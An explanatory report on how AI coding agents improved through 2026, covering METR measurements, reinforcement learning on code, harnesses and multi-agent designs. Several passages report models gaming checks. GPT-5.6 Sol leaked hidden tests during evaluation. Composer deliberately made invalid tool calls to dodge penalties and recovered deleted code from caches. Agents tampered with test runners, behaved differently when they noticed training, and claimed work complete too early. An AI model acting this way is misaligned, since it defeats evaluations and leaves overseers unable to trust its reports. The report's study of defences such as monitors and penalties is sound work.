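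Cheating caused an even bigger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

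| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for tasks it did not solve honestly. METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

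### Measurements from late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR released on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

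Records of real work show lower success rates than METR's task set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Almost a year earlier, a model had already reached a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take a person about five hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

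The first part of this argument is persuasive. Unlike much real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

OpenAI's figures do show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. If the two groups of tasks are otherwise similar, the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases the claim of a widening gap on an 80% success rate, at which OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The length of tasks that agents can sometimes complete may therefore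 be growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

Progress at Anthropic may also have sped up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that its index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot easily judge the estimate.

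## What drove the gains in coding ability

Between 2023 and 2026, companies trained larger models, let them reason at length before acting, gave them longer context windows and rebuilt their harnesses. They also began to train models directly on software tasks, where an attempt counted as a success if it passed a test suite. The public evidence is strongest for this last change, because several research groups have published their tasks, methods and scores.

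### Why code suits reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, including a lot of source code. This makes it good at writing plausible code but gives it little practice at finding a bug in an unfamiliar repository, noticing that a fix has failed, and trying another.

Developers have two main ways to supply that practice. In imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, they collect transcripts of successful work, often from a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model tries the tasks itself, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a higher reward. Reinforcement learning needs no transcripts, but it needs a reward that a computer can calculate thousands or millions of times without human help.

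Code supplies such a reward because a computer can run a program and its tests without anyone reading the program. Checking automatically whether a paragraph strikes the right tone is much harder. Models can also practice coding in very realistic conditions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, and notes that a coding environment is much easier to simulate faithfully than the physical world a robot works in. It also reports that the user is harder to simulate than the computer.

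### One round of training

Suppose the shop's developers fixed the comma bug two years ago and wrote a test for it. Researchers can turn that fix into a training task, just as SWE-bench turns fixes into test tasks, and hide the developers' test from the agent.

The training software opens, say, eight sandboxes, each with its own copy of the repository, and the model works on the bug in all of them. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. One attempt might put quotation marks around every field, while another deletes the comma from the name, corrupting the data. When an attempt ends, the software runs the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

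The software then uses the rewards to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The usual method is a policy gradient, and a simple version of the formula is:

g = (1/N) × Σ (r_i − b) × ∇ log π(attempt i)

N is the number of attempts, r_i is the reward for attempt i, and b is the baseline, here the group's average reward. The difference r_i − b is the attempt's advantage. π(attempt i) is the probability that the model gives to everything it wrote in that attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction g.

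If two of the eight attempts pass, the baseline is 2/8 = 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing attempt has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the two passing attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the six failing ones, with each pass weighted three times as heavily as each failure. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +0.875, so rarer successes count for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the model.

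Tasks therefore have to be about as hard as the model can manage. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. That is 99% for a task it solves half the time and only 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. With 64 attempts, the 8% rises to 47%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per round and up to 200 turns per attempt. This takes a lot of compute but lets a model learn from tasks it rarely solves.

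Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of a smaller run in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They trained a model with 9 billion weights for 80 rounds, with 16 tasks per round and eight attempts per task, or 10,240 attempts in total. In three such runs on the same tasks, 62% of the groups of eight attempts had mixed results. The other 38%, in which all eight attempts had the same result, had no effect on the model.

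Cursor used a method called GRPO but left out one step of its original form, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. To see why, suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because their style is slightly worse. Dividing would make the advantages +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Training would then push the model as strongly toward a trivial improvement in style as toward working code.

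The formula also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt counts as much as the edit that fixed the bug. This partly averages out over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successful ones. The problem gets worse as attempts get longer, since one reward then has to cover hundreds of decisions.

### What the open recipes achieved

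*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public collection of training tasks for coding agents, a small set of 2,438 tasks from Python projects. Training models on transcripts of agents working on these tasks raised scores by up to 19 percentage points. Adding a second model, trained to choose among several attempts, brought the system to 32.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

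*SWE-RL* (2025) introduced a reward that needs no tests. The reward is higher the more closely the model's change matches the one the developers made. This makes a large part of GitHub's history usable for training, but a correct fix that looks different from the original gets a low reward.

Two other 2025 projects kept the tests. *SWE-smith* (2025) created 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, largely by putting new bugs into working code, and used imitation to train a model that solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Together AI trained an agent from the open model Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks, according to its technical post, *DeepSWE* (2025). The agent solved 42.2% of the same benchmark with one attempt per task. According to the model's download page, *DeepSWE-Preview*, 200 rounds of training raised its score by about 20%, which presumably means percentage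 points.

The collections have since grown much larger. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces the growth from SWE-Gym to SWE-rebench V2, which covers 20 programming languages, and SWE-Universe, which showed that about a million tasks are feasible. The clearest before-and-after result of the year is in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), where the Scale-SWE agent's score rose from 22.0% to 64.0%.

| Recipe | Date | Tasks in the collection | Training method | SWE-bench Verified |
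|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | Imitation, then a model that picks among attempts | 32.0% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | 50,000 | Imitation | 40.2% |
| DeepSWE | July 2025 | About 4,500 | Reinforcement learning | 42.2%, up by about 20 points |
| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | 100,000 | Imitation | 64.0%, up from 22.0% |

The table does not show that imitation works better than reinforcement learning. A score like 64.0% partly reflects the ability of the stronger model being imitated, and the recipes also start from different models. All of the recipes use tasks that a computer can check. These tasks help with imitation too, because developers can discard transcripts in which the tests failed.

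The number of tasks in a training set does not reliably predict how much a model will learn from it. In a controlled comparison, the Scale-SWE project trained models on SWE-Gym and on SWE-smith, and SWE-smith gave slightly worse results despite being about twenty times as large. The project concludes that models learn more from the real bugs in SWE-Gym than from the artificial ones in SWE-smith. This is reasonable, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as which repositories they cover.

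Zhang and colleagues examined whether the tests reward the right attempts. As the audits of SWE-bench found, a test can reject a correct fix by checking for something the bug report does not mention. They had models from Anthropic and OpenAI examine the tests in SWE-Gym one check at a time. If a check looked unfair, the models had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% failed the audit. In one task, adding a sentence to the description raised the untrained model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

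Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves. This appears to remove many bad tasks, since the audit found an unfair test in 74% of the never-solved tasks in one training set, compared with 20% of those that the model sometimes solved. But dropping them did not improve the trained model, because the formula makes all the advantages zero when every attempt fails. A never-solved task therefore wastes computing time but does little other damage. The harmful tasks are those that the model sometimes solves by a lucky guess at an unstated detail, because training then reinforces the guess. These made up about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned.

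Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on an equal number of original tasks of similar difficulty. The effect is small beside the 42 points of Scale-SWE, but the original tasks had already gone through some screening. The result also comes from a single small model. Language models made most of the judgements about what counts as a reasonable fix, and when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements, both agreed on 33.

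The audit also found that about 26% of the distinct changes that passed the tests were wrong. The researchers added tests that caught a quarter of these, but the trained model's scores did not change detectably. Such errors may do little harm in training, or catching a quarter of them may not be enough to matter.

Nobody outside the large companies has published a comparable audit at their scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on 10,500 processors that produced more than 100 million attempts, roughly 10,000 times as many as in one of the runs by Zhang and colleagues. Reflection, which releases its models for anyone to download, says abilities kept improving as it spent more on reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. The run covered mathematics, web search and office work as well as code.

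### What Cursor discloses about Composer

Composer has one of the more detailed public records among commercial coding models. When Cursor released the first version in October 2025, it said that teaching the model to use its tools required running hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor avoided saying which model it had started from.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built its model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that users' agents have. Cursor rewarded correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, gave smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalized habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it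 unfinished.

The model also learned to write its own summaries when its context window filled up. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favours summaries that keep what later work needs. Cursor says this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarising prompt.

On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. This is a large gain, but Cursor wrote the benchmark, ran the test and trained Composer for this kind of work. Still, CursorBench is more demanding than SWE-bench in some ways. Its median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, and its task descriptions are much shorter.

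During Cursor's reinforcement learning run, the model's average score and its best result from several attempts both rose, which suggests that it learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent, so that it finds on the first attempt what it could already have found within several. If so, the average score should rise while the best result stays about the same. Cursor's evidence comes only from its own tasks, and the original model might have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

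Composer 2.5 started from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that it was trained with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest running, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The reward is based on tests for the missing feature.

Cursor also found a way to correct a single mistake in a long attempt. If the model calls a tool that does not exist but still solves the task hundreds of calls later, the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how it changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

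The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If both figures use the same accounting, Cursor nearly doubled the computing it put into its own training between the two versions. Over the same period, Composer's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to more programming languages, rose from 73.7% to 79.8%.

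Cursor trains on its users' reactions too. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, checks for regressions and releases the new version. In a test on Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they were measured in real work, which benchmarks only approximate.

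### Reward hacking

A model trained on a reward learns whatever raises the reward, which is sometimes not what its developers want. Reward hacking means satisfying the check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this during an evaluation. Reward hacking is more serious in training, because each successful hack gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

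Many tricks involve finding the answer instead of working it out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that obtained the published fix for a bug and based their own change on it. When Cursor deleted a function for Composer 2.5 to rebuild, the model found a leftover cache file from a Python tool, worked out the file's format and recovered the function's signature. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct an interface it needed.

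Other tricks exploit the way developers calculate the reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded attempt had no effect on training, while a failed one had a negative advantage. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

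The obvious countermeasure is to remove opportunities for hacking. Xiaomi's team prepared its environments so that solutions would not leak from the files or the network, then used a separate "hack agent" to search for remaining weaknesses. It also trained the model on examples it had created from earlier cases of hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, recommends filtering the agent's commands so that it cannot succeed by sabotaging the tests.

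Developers will miss some of the ways agents can exploit an environment, so they also monitor what agents do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports an automatic review of a Qwen model's attempts in an environment that developers had already made harder to exploit. About 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 41% of those that tampered with the system running the tests and 52% of those that fitted the code too closely to the visible tests.

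The tricks did not improve the overall odds of success, which suggests that the defences worked. The tricks may still have helped in some cases, because agents may resort to them mostly on tasks they would otherwise fail. Agents also tailored code to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, which is often enough to matter even if it rarely helps. The project added a monitor that watches the agent's behaviour during training as well as its final result.

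When a monitor detects a hack, developers can reduce the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested such penalties in a small artificial setting and compared them with inoculation prompting, in which developers openly tell the model to exploit the loophole during training, then remove that instruction when the model goes into use. Inoculation nearly eliminated hacking in use, but the model's real performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. With penalties, real performance recovered and kept improving. However, hacks were easy to detect in this setting because each one changed a file that a simple comparison could check, whereas looking up a published fix leaves no such trace in the final code.

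A model may also recognise that it is in training. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said on a Sequoia Capital podcast that the model behaves differently in reinforcement learning than in real use and tries tricks when it notices that the environment is fake. If so, good behaviour in a test environment is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, and bad behaviour there may make the model look worse than it is in real use.

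Tests also give no credit for partial progress. *SWE-RM* (2025) proposes using a model to score attempts without running the code, which can distinguish an attempt that nearly works from one that is far off. This avoids some faults of the tests, but the model in training can also learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

### Larger models, longer reasoning and more attempts

Reinforcement learning works on top of a base model, and a better base model gets more out of it. Cursor tested this by giving three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, then putting each through the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned afterwards. *SWE-Dev* (2025) similarly found that larger models gained more from additional training examples.

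Size seems to matter less than the training tasks, at least among open models. *OpenSWE* trained two Qwen2.5 models and reports scores of 62.4% for the one with 32 billion weights and 66.0% for the one with 72 billion, so more than doubling the size added 3.6 points. *SWE-smith* had earlier reached only 40.2% with a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. OpenSWE's recipe scored about 22 points higher at the same size, though the two recipes differ in more than their training tasks.

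Companies are still investing in larger base models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the two companies' model was close to release. It does not build on an open model, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* puts its computing at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models.

Newer models also write out their reasoning before they act. This lets a model compare explanations for a bug or plan an edit, but it takes time and tokens. Many models now have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason. The benefit of reasoning is hard to separate from the benefit of training, because reinforcement learning also changes how long a model reasons and what it does with the extra tokens. DeepSWE, for example, started from a model that already reasoned before answering, and it reasoned this way throughout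 its reinforcement learning.

Cursor shapes this behaviour directly by subtracting a penalty for effort from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, and the next 5 units add another 2. The penalty for each extra unit therefore shrinks as an attempt gets longer. The model learns to be quick on easy requests, where a few unnecessary steps are annoying, and to keep going on hard ones.

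Longer context windows helped mostly by removing an obstacle that the best models had already overcome by 2024. Composer 2 was trained with windows of up to 256,000 tokens, and Beam accepts a million. A larger window makes little difference for a short bug fix. On longer jobs, Composer's training suggests that good summaries can partly replace a larger window.

The effect of more attempts is easier to measure, because the model's weights stay the same. DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task and 59% when it used more computing on each task. It solved 71.0% when a task counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The extra computing added about 17 points, almost as many as reinforcement learning had.

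Repeated attempts also had limits. If each attempt had had an independent 42.2% chance of solving any given task, 16 attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of the tasks. They solved 71.0%, because some tasks were beyond the model or had faulty tests.

In real work, an agent that makes several attempts at fixing a bug also needs a way to pick the right one, since an open bug has no hidden tests to check them against. *R2E-Gym* (2025) combined an agent that writes and runs new tests with a model that judges attempts without running them. The two made different mistakes, and together they brought the project's system to 51% on SWE-bench Verified.

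Cheaper inference, meaning a lower cost of running a model, lets the same budget pay for more attempts, longer reasoning and more training, though it does not improve a model's answers by itself. Training benefits because much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of running the model. The mixture-of-experts design reduces costs by using only part of the model for each token. Beam, for example, has 501 billion weights but uses about 23 billion at a time. According to The Decoder, Composer 2.5 costs less than a dollar per task on Cursor's benchmark, while competing models cost up to eleven dollars.

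### Model or harness

Researchers can measure how much a harness contributes by running one model in several harnesses, and how much a model contributes by running several models in one harness. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* has data for a small comparison of both kinds. It lists two scores each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. One score comes from the public leaderboard, where the models ran in Claude Code, and the other was published by Anthropic.

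| Model | Claude Code, public leaderboard | Anthropic's published score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 65.4% |

The newer model scored 5.9 points higher than the older one on the leaderboard and 5.6 points higher in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's set-up added 7.7 points to the older model's leaderboard score and 7.4 to the newer one's. The set-up therefore made slightly more difference than the three months of progress between the two models. The harness may not explain all of that difference, since the two tests may also have used different time limits or amounts of computing.

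Other models' scores also vary with the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 scored 2 points lower in Cursor's harness than its maker reported, and Kimi K2.5 scored 8 points lower. The largest gap on Terminal-Bench was 12.5 points, for GPT-5.3 Codex, although Cursor counted as failures three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, scored 3.4 points higher in Cursor's harness than in its maker's test, so a company's own harness is not always the best one for its model.

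Newer models did much better than older ones in the same Cursor harness. On CursorBench, Opus 4.5 scored 48.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%, while GPT-5.2 scored 56.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%. The improvement does not seem to depend on a full commercial harness like Cursor's, given the results that mini-SWE-agent's developers report for their very small one.

Better models probably account for most of the gains since 2023. Scores on SWE-bench rose from 2% to about 80%, while a good harness adds a few points to a model's score, occasionally more than ten. This comparison understates the harness's contribution, because an agent that cannot run tests or open files could hardly attempt these tasks. Once a harness provides those tools, further changes bring smaller gains.

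Nobody can divide the credit exactly between models and harnesses, because companies now train models inside the harnesses they will work in. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, which is 8.6 points above Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's harness (65.1%) but only 0.7 above the score Moonshot reports from its own test (73.0%). Much of what Composer 2 learned for this benchmark may therefore have been how to use Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is 14.4 points over Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 and 10.9 over Moonshot's, so there the training seems to have added more than familiarity with the tools.

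Some of what models learn carries over to other harnesses. Training on the audited tasks of Zhang and colleagues improved results on SWE-bench Pro, even though the harness, the programming languages and the limits on the agent all differed from those in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that training models in a fixed procedure, where they don't choose their own steps, later helped when models worked as agents.

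The most direct test would be to run Composer in several other companies' harnesses and compare its results with Kimi K2.5's. Outsiders cannot easily do this because, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own product.

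## How work is divided among agents

A single agent has one context window and does one thing at a time, however good its model is. Several agents can work at once, each with its own window, but then no agent has read everything. Five arrangements for dividing the work are common. In one of them, planners break a goal into tasks and assign them without writing code themselves, and each worker carries out one task.

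| Arrangement | Who plans | What each agent knows | Who talks to whom | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed job roles in sequence | The system's designers set the steps in advance | Its own job and the output of earlier jobs | Each role passes documents or code to later ones | An early mistake shapes everything after it |
| Equal agents with a shared task list | Every agent chooses its own work | The list and its own task | Everyone, directly or through the list | Agents wait for each other and avoid the hard parts |
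| One lead with helpers | The lead | A helper knows only what the lead wrote to it and what it reads itself | Helpers report to the lead | The lead omits a detail or takes on too much |
| Writer and critic | Usually the writer, or an agent above both | The critic sees some or all of the writer's work | The two exchange code and comments | Both overlook the same mistake |
| Tree of planners and workers | Each planner, for its own part | A planner knows its part, a worker one task | Messages go up and down the tree | Two branches solve the same problem differently |

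If all agents may talk to each other, the number of links grows much faster than the number of agents, because n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links. In a tree, every agent except the top one reports to exactly one other, so there are only n − 1 links. With 16 agents, that is 120 links if all may talk to each other and 15 in a tree. With 300 agents, it is 44,850 and 299.

The disadvantage of a tree is that information has to pass through more agents. If a planner directs three subplanners, and each of those directs four workers, a worker's discovery takes four messages to reach a worker in another branch. If each message preserved 90% of the useful detail, only about 66% would arrive.

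### Fixed job roles: MetaGPT and ChatDev

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes five agents that work in a set order, each with its own job title. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. The architect uses that document to decide on the files, data structures and interfaces, and the project manager divides the design into tasks. The engineer writes the code, and the tester checks it.

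MetaGPT's agents exchange documents in set formats because free conversation can distort a message a little each time an agent passes it on. The agents put these documents in a shared pool, and each takes the ones relevant to its job. The engineer agent also runs its code and tries up to three times to fix it.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the roles helped by removing some of them. An engineer agent working alone scored 1 out of 4 for how well its programs ran, and people had to make 10 corrections. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. These figures are averages over only two tasks.

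*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the conversation but limited it to two agents at a time. It has design, coding and testing phases, each split into smaller jobs. For each job, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions until they agree. In code review, for example, a reviewer talks to a programmer. The agent proposing solutions can ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a library, before it answers. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase. This saves context but discards the reasons for the solution.

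MetaGPT and ChatDev each did better in their own developers' tests. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for running properly and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues used a different set of tasks and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. They also scored overall quality, giving ChatDev 0.40, MetaGPT 0.15, and GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent, 0.14. In that test, at least, dividing the work among five roles gave MetaGPT very little advantage over a single agent.

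When agents work in a fixed sequence, it is hard to recover from a bad early decision. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) used the original MetaGPT as a baseline and found that it placed files where the architect agent's design specified instead of where the task required. The later agents had worked from the design without looking at the environment in which the program had to run.

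*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 studies of multi-agent systems that write code, and reports that inconsistency, high computing costs and limited context still hold these systems back.

### A lead with helpers, and a critic

A lead agent can decide how to divide the work after it sees the request. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of a small bookmarks manager built with Claude Code. The lead assigned the database to one helper, the rules for valid input to another and the web interface to a third. The first two worked at the same time and each left a report file, which the third read before it began. The whole job used about 220,000 tokens.

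The lead had to work out this order itself, and with more helpers its context would fill up with their reports. Osmani therefore suggests arranging the agents in a small tree for a job that needs six helpers, with two feature leads so that the main agent deals with only those two.

Any of these arrangements can include a reviewer agent. Osmani recommends one permanent reviewer for every three or four agents writing code. The reviewer can run tests and security scans but cannot edit code, and it examines each finished task before the lead sees it.

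The information a reviewer receives affects which mistakes it can find. Cursor tried reviewers that received a worker's full record, only its output, or only the codebase, and it also varied the models. Lin reports that no type of reviewer caught everything, but that different types worked well together. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the mistakes and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If they always miss the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing. Lin suspects that combining reviewers contributed a lot to the quality of Cursor's later runs, but gives no measurement of the effect.

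### Cursor's browser project

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started building a web browser in late 2025 to test what the newest models could do. The project, later named FastRender, became Cursor's main trial of multi-agent designs. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains what went wrong with each design.

Lin first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and kept reporting success far too early. Lin then had an agent identify which pieces could be worked on in parallel and started agents on them by hand. Work went faster, but the results were not much better, because the agents could not communicate or comment on the project as a whole. Cursor also switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely.

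**A shared file with locks.** In the first automatic version, all agents had equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Most of their time went on waiting, and 20 agents achieved the throughput of one to three. (Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's first account of the project, says two or three.)

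Cursor replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's edit would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for the whole browser, so the code kept changing for long periods without much progress.

Cursor then gave agents separate roles. A planner laid out the approach and the results it should produce. An executor took responsibility for the plan and started workers on its tasks. When the workers finished, a judge decided whether the system needed another round. This solved many coordination problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker. Because all the planning came first, an agent that went in the wrong direction often continued until the next round.

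**One continuous executor.** To make the system more flexible, Cursor let the executor plan as well, so it could change course at any time without waiting for every worker. Cursor also removed the judge and required agents to rewrite their notes regularly instead of adding to them, so that old information would not build up.

The executor soon began to pause at random, write code itself, start too few workers and claim that the work was complete. Lin blames the number of jobs the executor had at once, which included research, planning, supervising workers, reviewing code and merging their changes. This explanation fits the symptoms, though Lin does not describe a test that would rule out other causes.

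**Recursive planners and isolated workers.** In the design Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the entire request but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part in the same way. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, without contact with other workers. It then writes a handoff, a message with its result and what it learned, which the system delivers to the planner that requested the task. A planner can create more tasks in response to new handoffs, even after it has declared its part finished.

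Cursor also dropped an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. In its first account, the company mentions a judge alongside planners and subplanners, so the designs may have overlapped more than this sequence suggests.

In a later article, Lin argues that the tree works mainly because it saves context, keeping code out of the planners' context windows and plans out of the workers'. Lin suspects this matters more than having many agents work at once. But agents in a tree can miss decisions they need to know about. Two planners sometimes built the same feature in different ways because neither knew about the other, so Cursor told planners to settle shared design questions before handing out the work.

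### The final run

At its peak, the final system made about 1,000 commits an hour, and it used 10 million tool calls over a week. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents were running at the busiest time, roughly 300 on each machine. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not redirect it. The repository then had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all of them came from that week, the average was only about 180 an hour.

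To reach this speed, Cursor let workers commit code with small errors for other agents to repair. When it had required every commit to be correct, a single typo could hold up the whole system, because many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin describes the error rate as small and stable but gives no figure. He recommends keeping a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly copies the code and repairs it before release.

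The written instructions had a large effect because hundreds of agents followed them for days. When Cursor asked agents to implement the web standards, they spent time on features that few pages use. They neglected speed until Cursor asked for it and set time limits. Cursor also had not specified which existing libraries they could use, so they used outside code for parts of a browser that was supposed to be built from scratch. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine instead of waiting for the project's own to be finished.

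Cursor found that firm limits such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. Asking for 20 to 100 tasks also made planners much more ambitious than asking for "many tasks", which produced only a few. In a later run, Cursor named the forbidden libraries and split the browser into many separate packages, which reduced the time agents spent waiting for code to compile. That run worked several times faster than the earlier ones. Lin concludes in the first account that the instructions matter more than the model or the harness, although Cursor changed all three during the project.

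### How good was the browser?

Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers had mostly got agents to work together for days without drifting from the task. Outsiders who examined the browser itself were less impressed.

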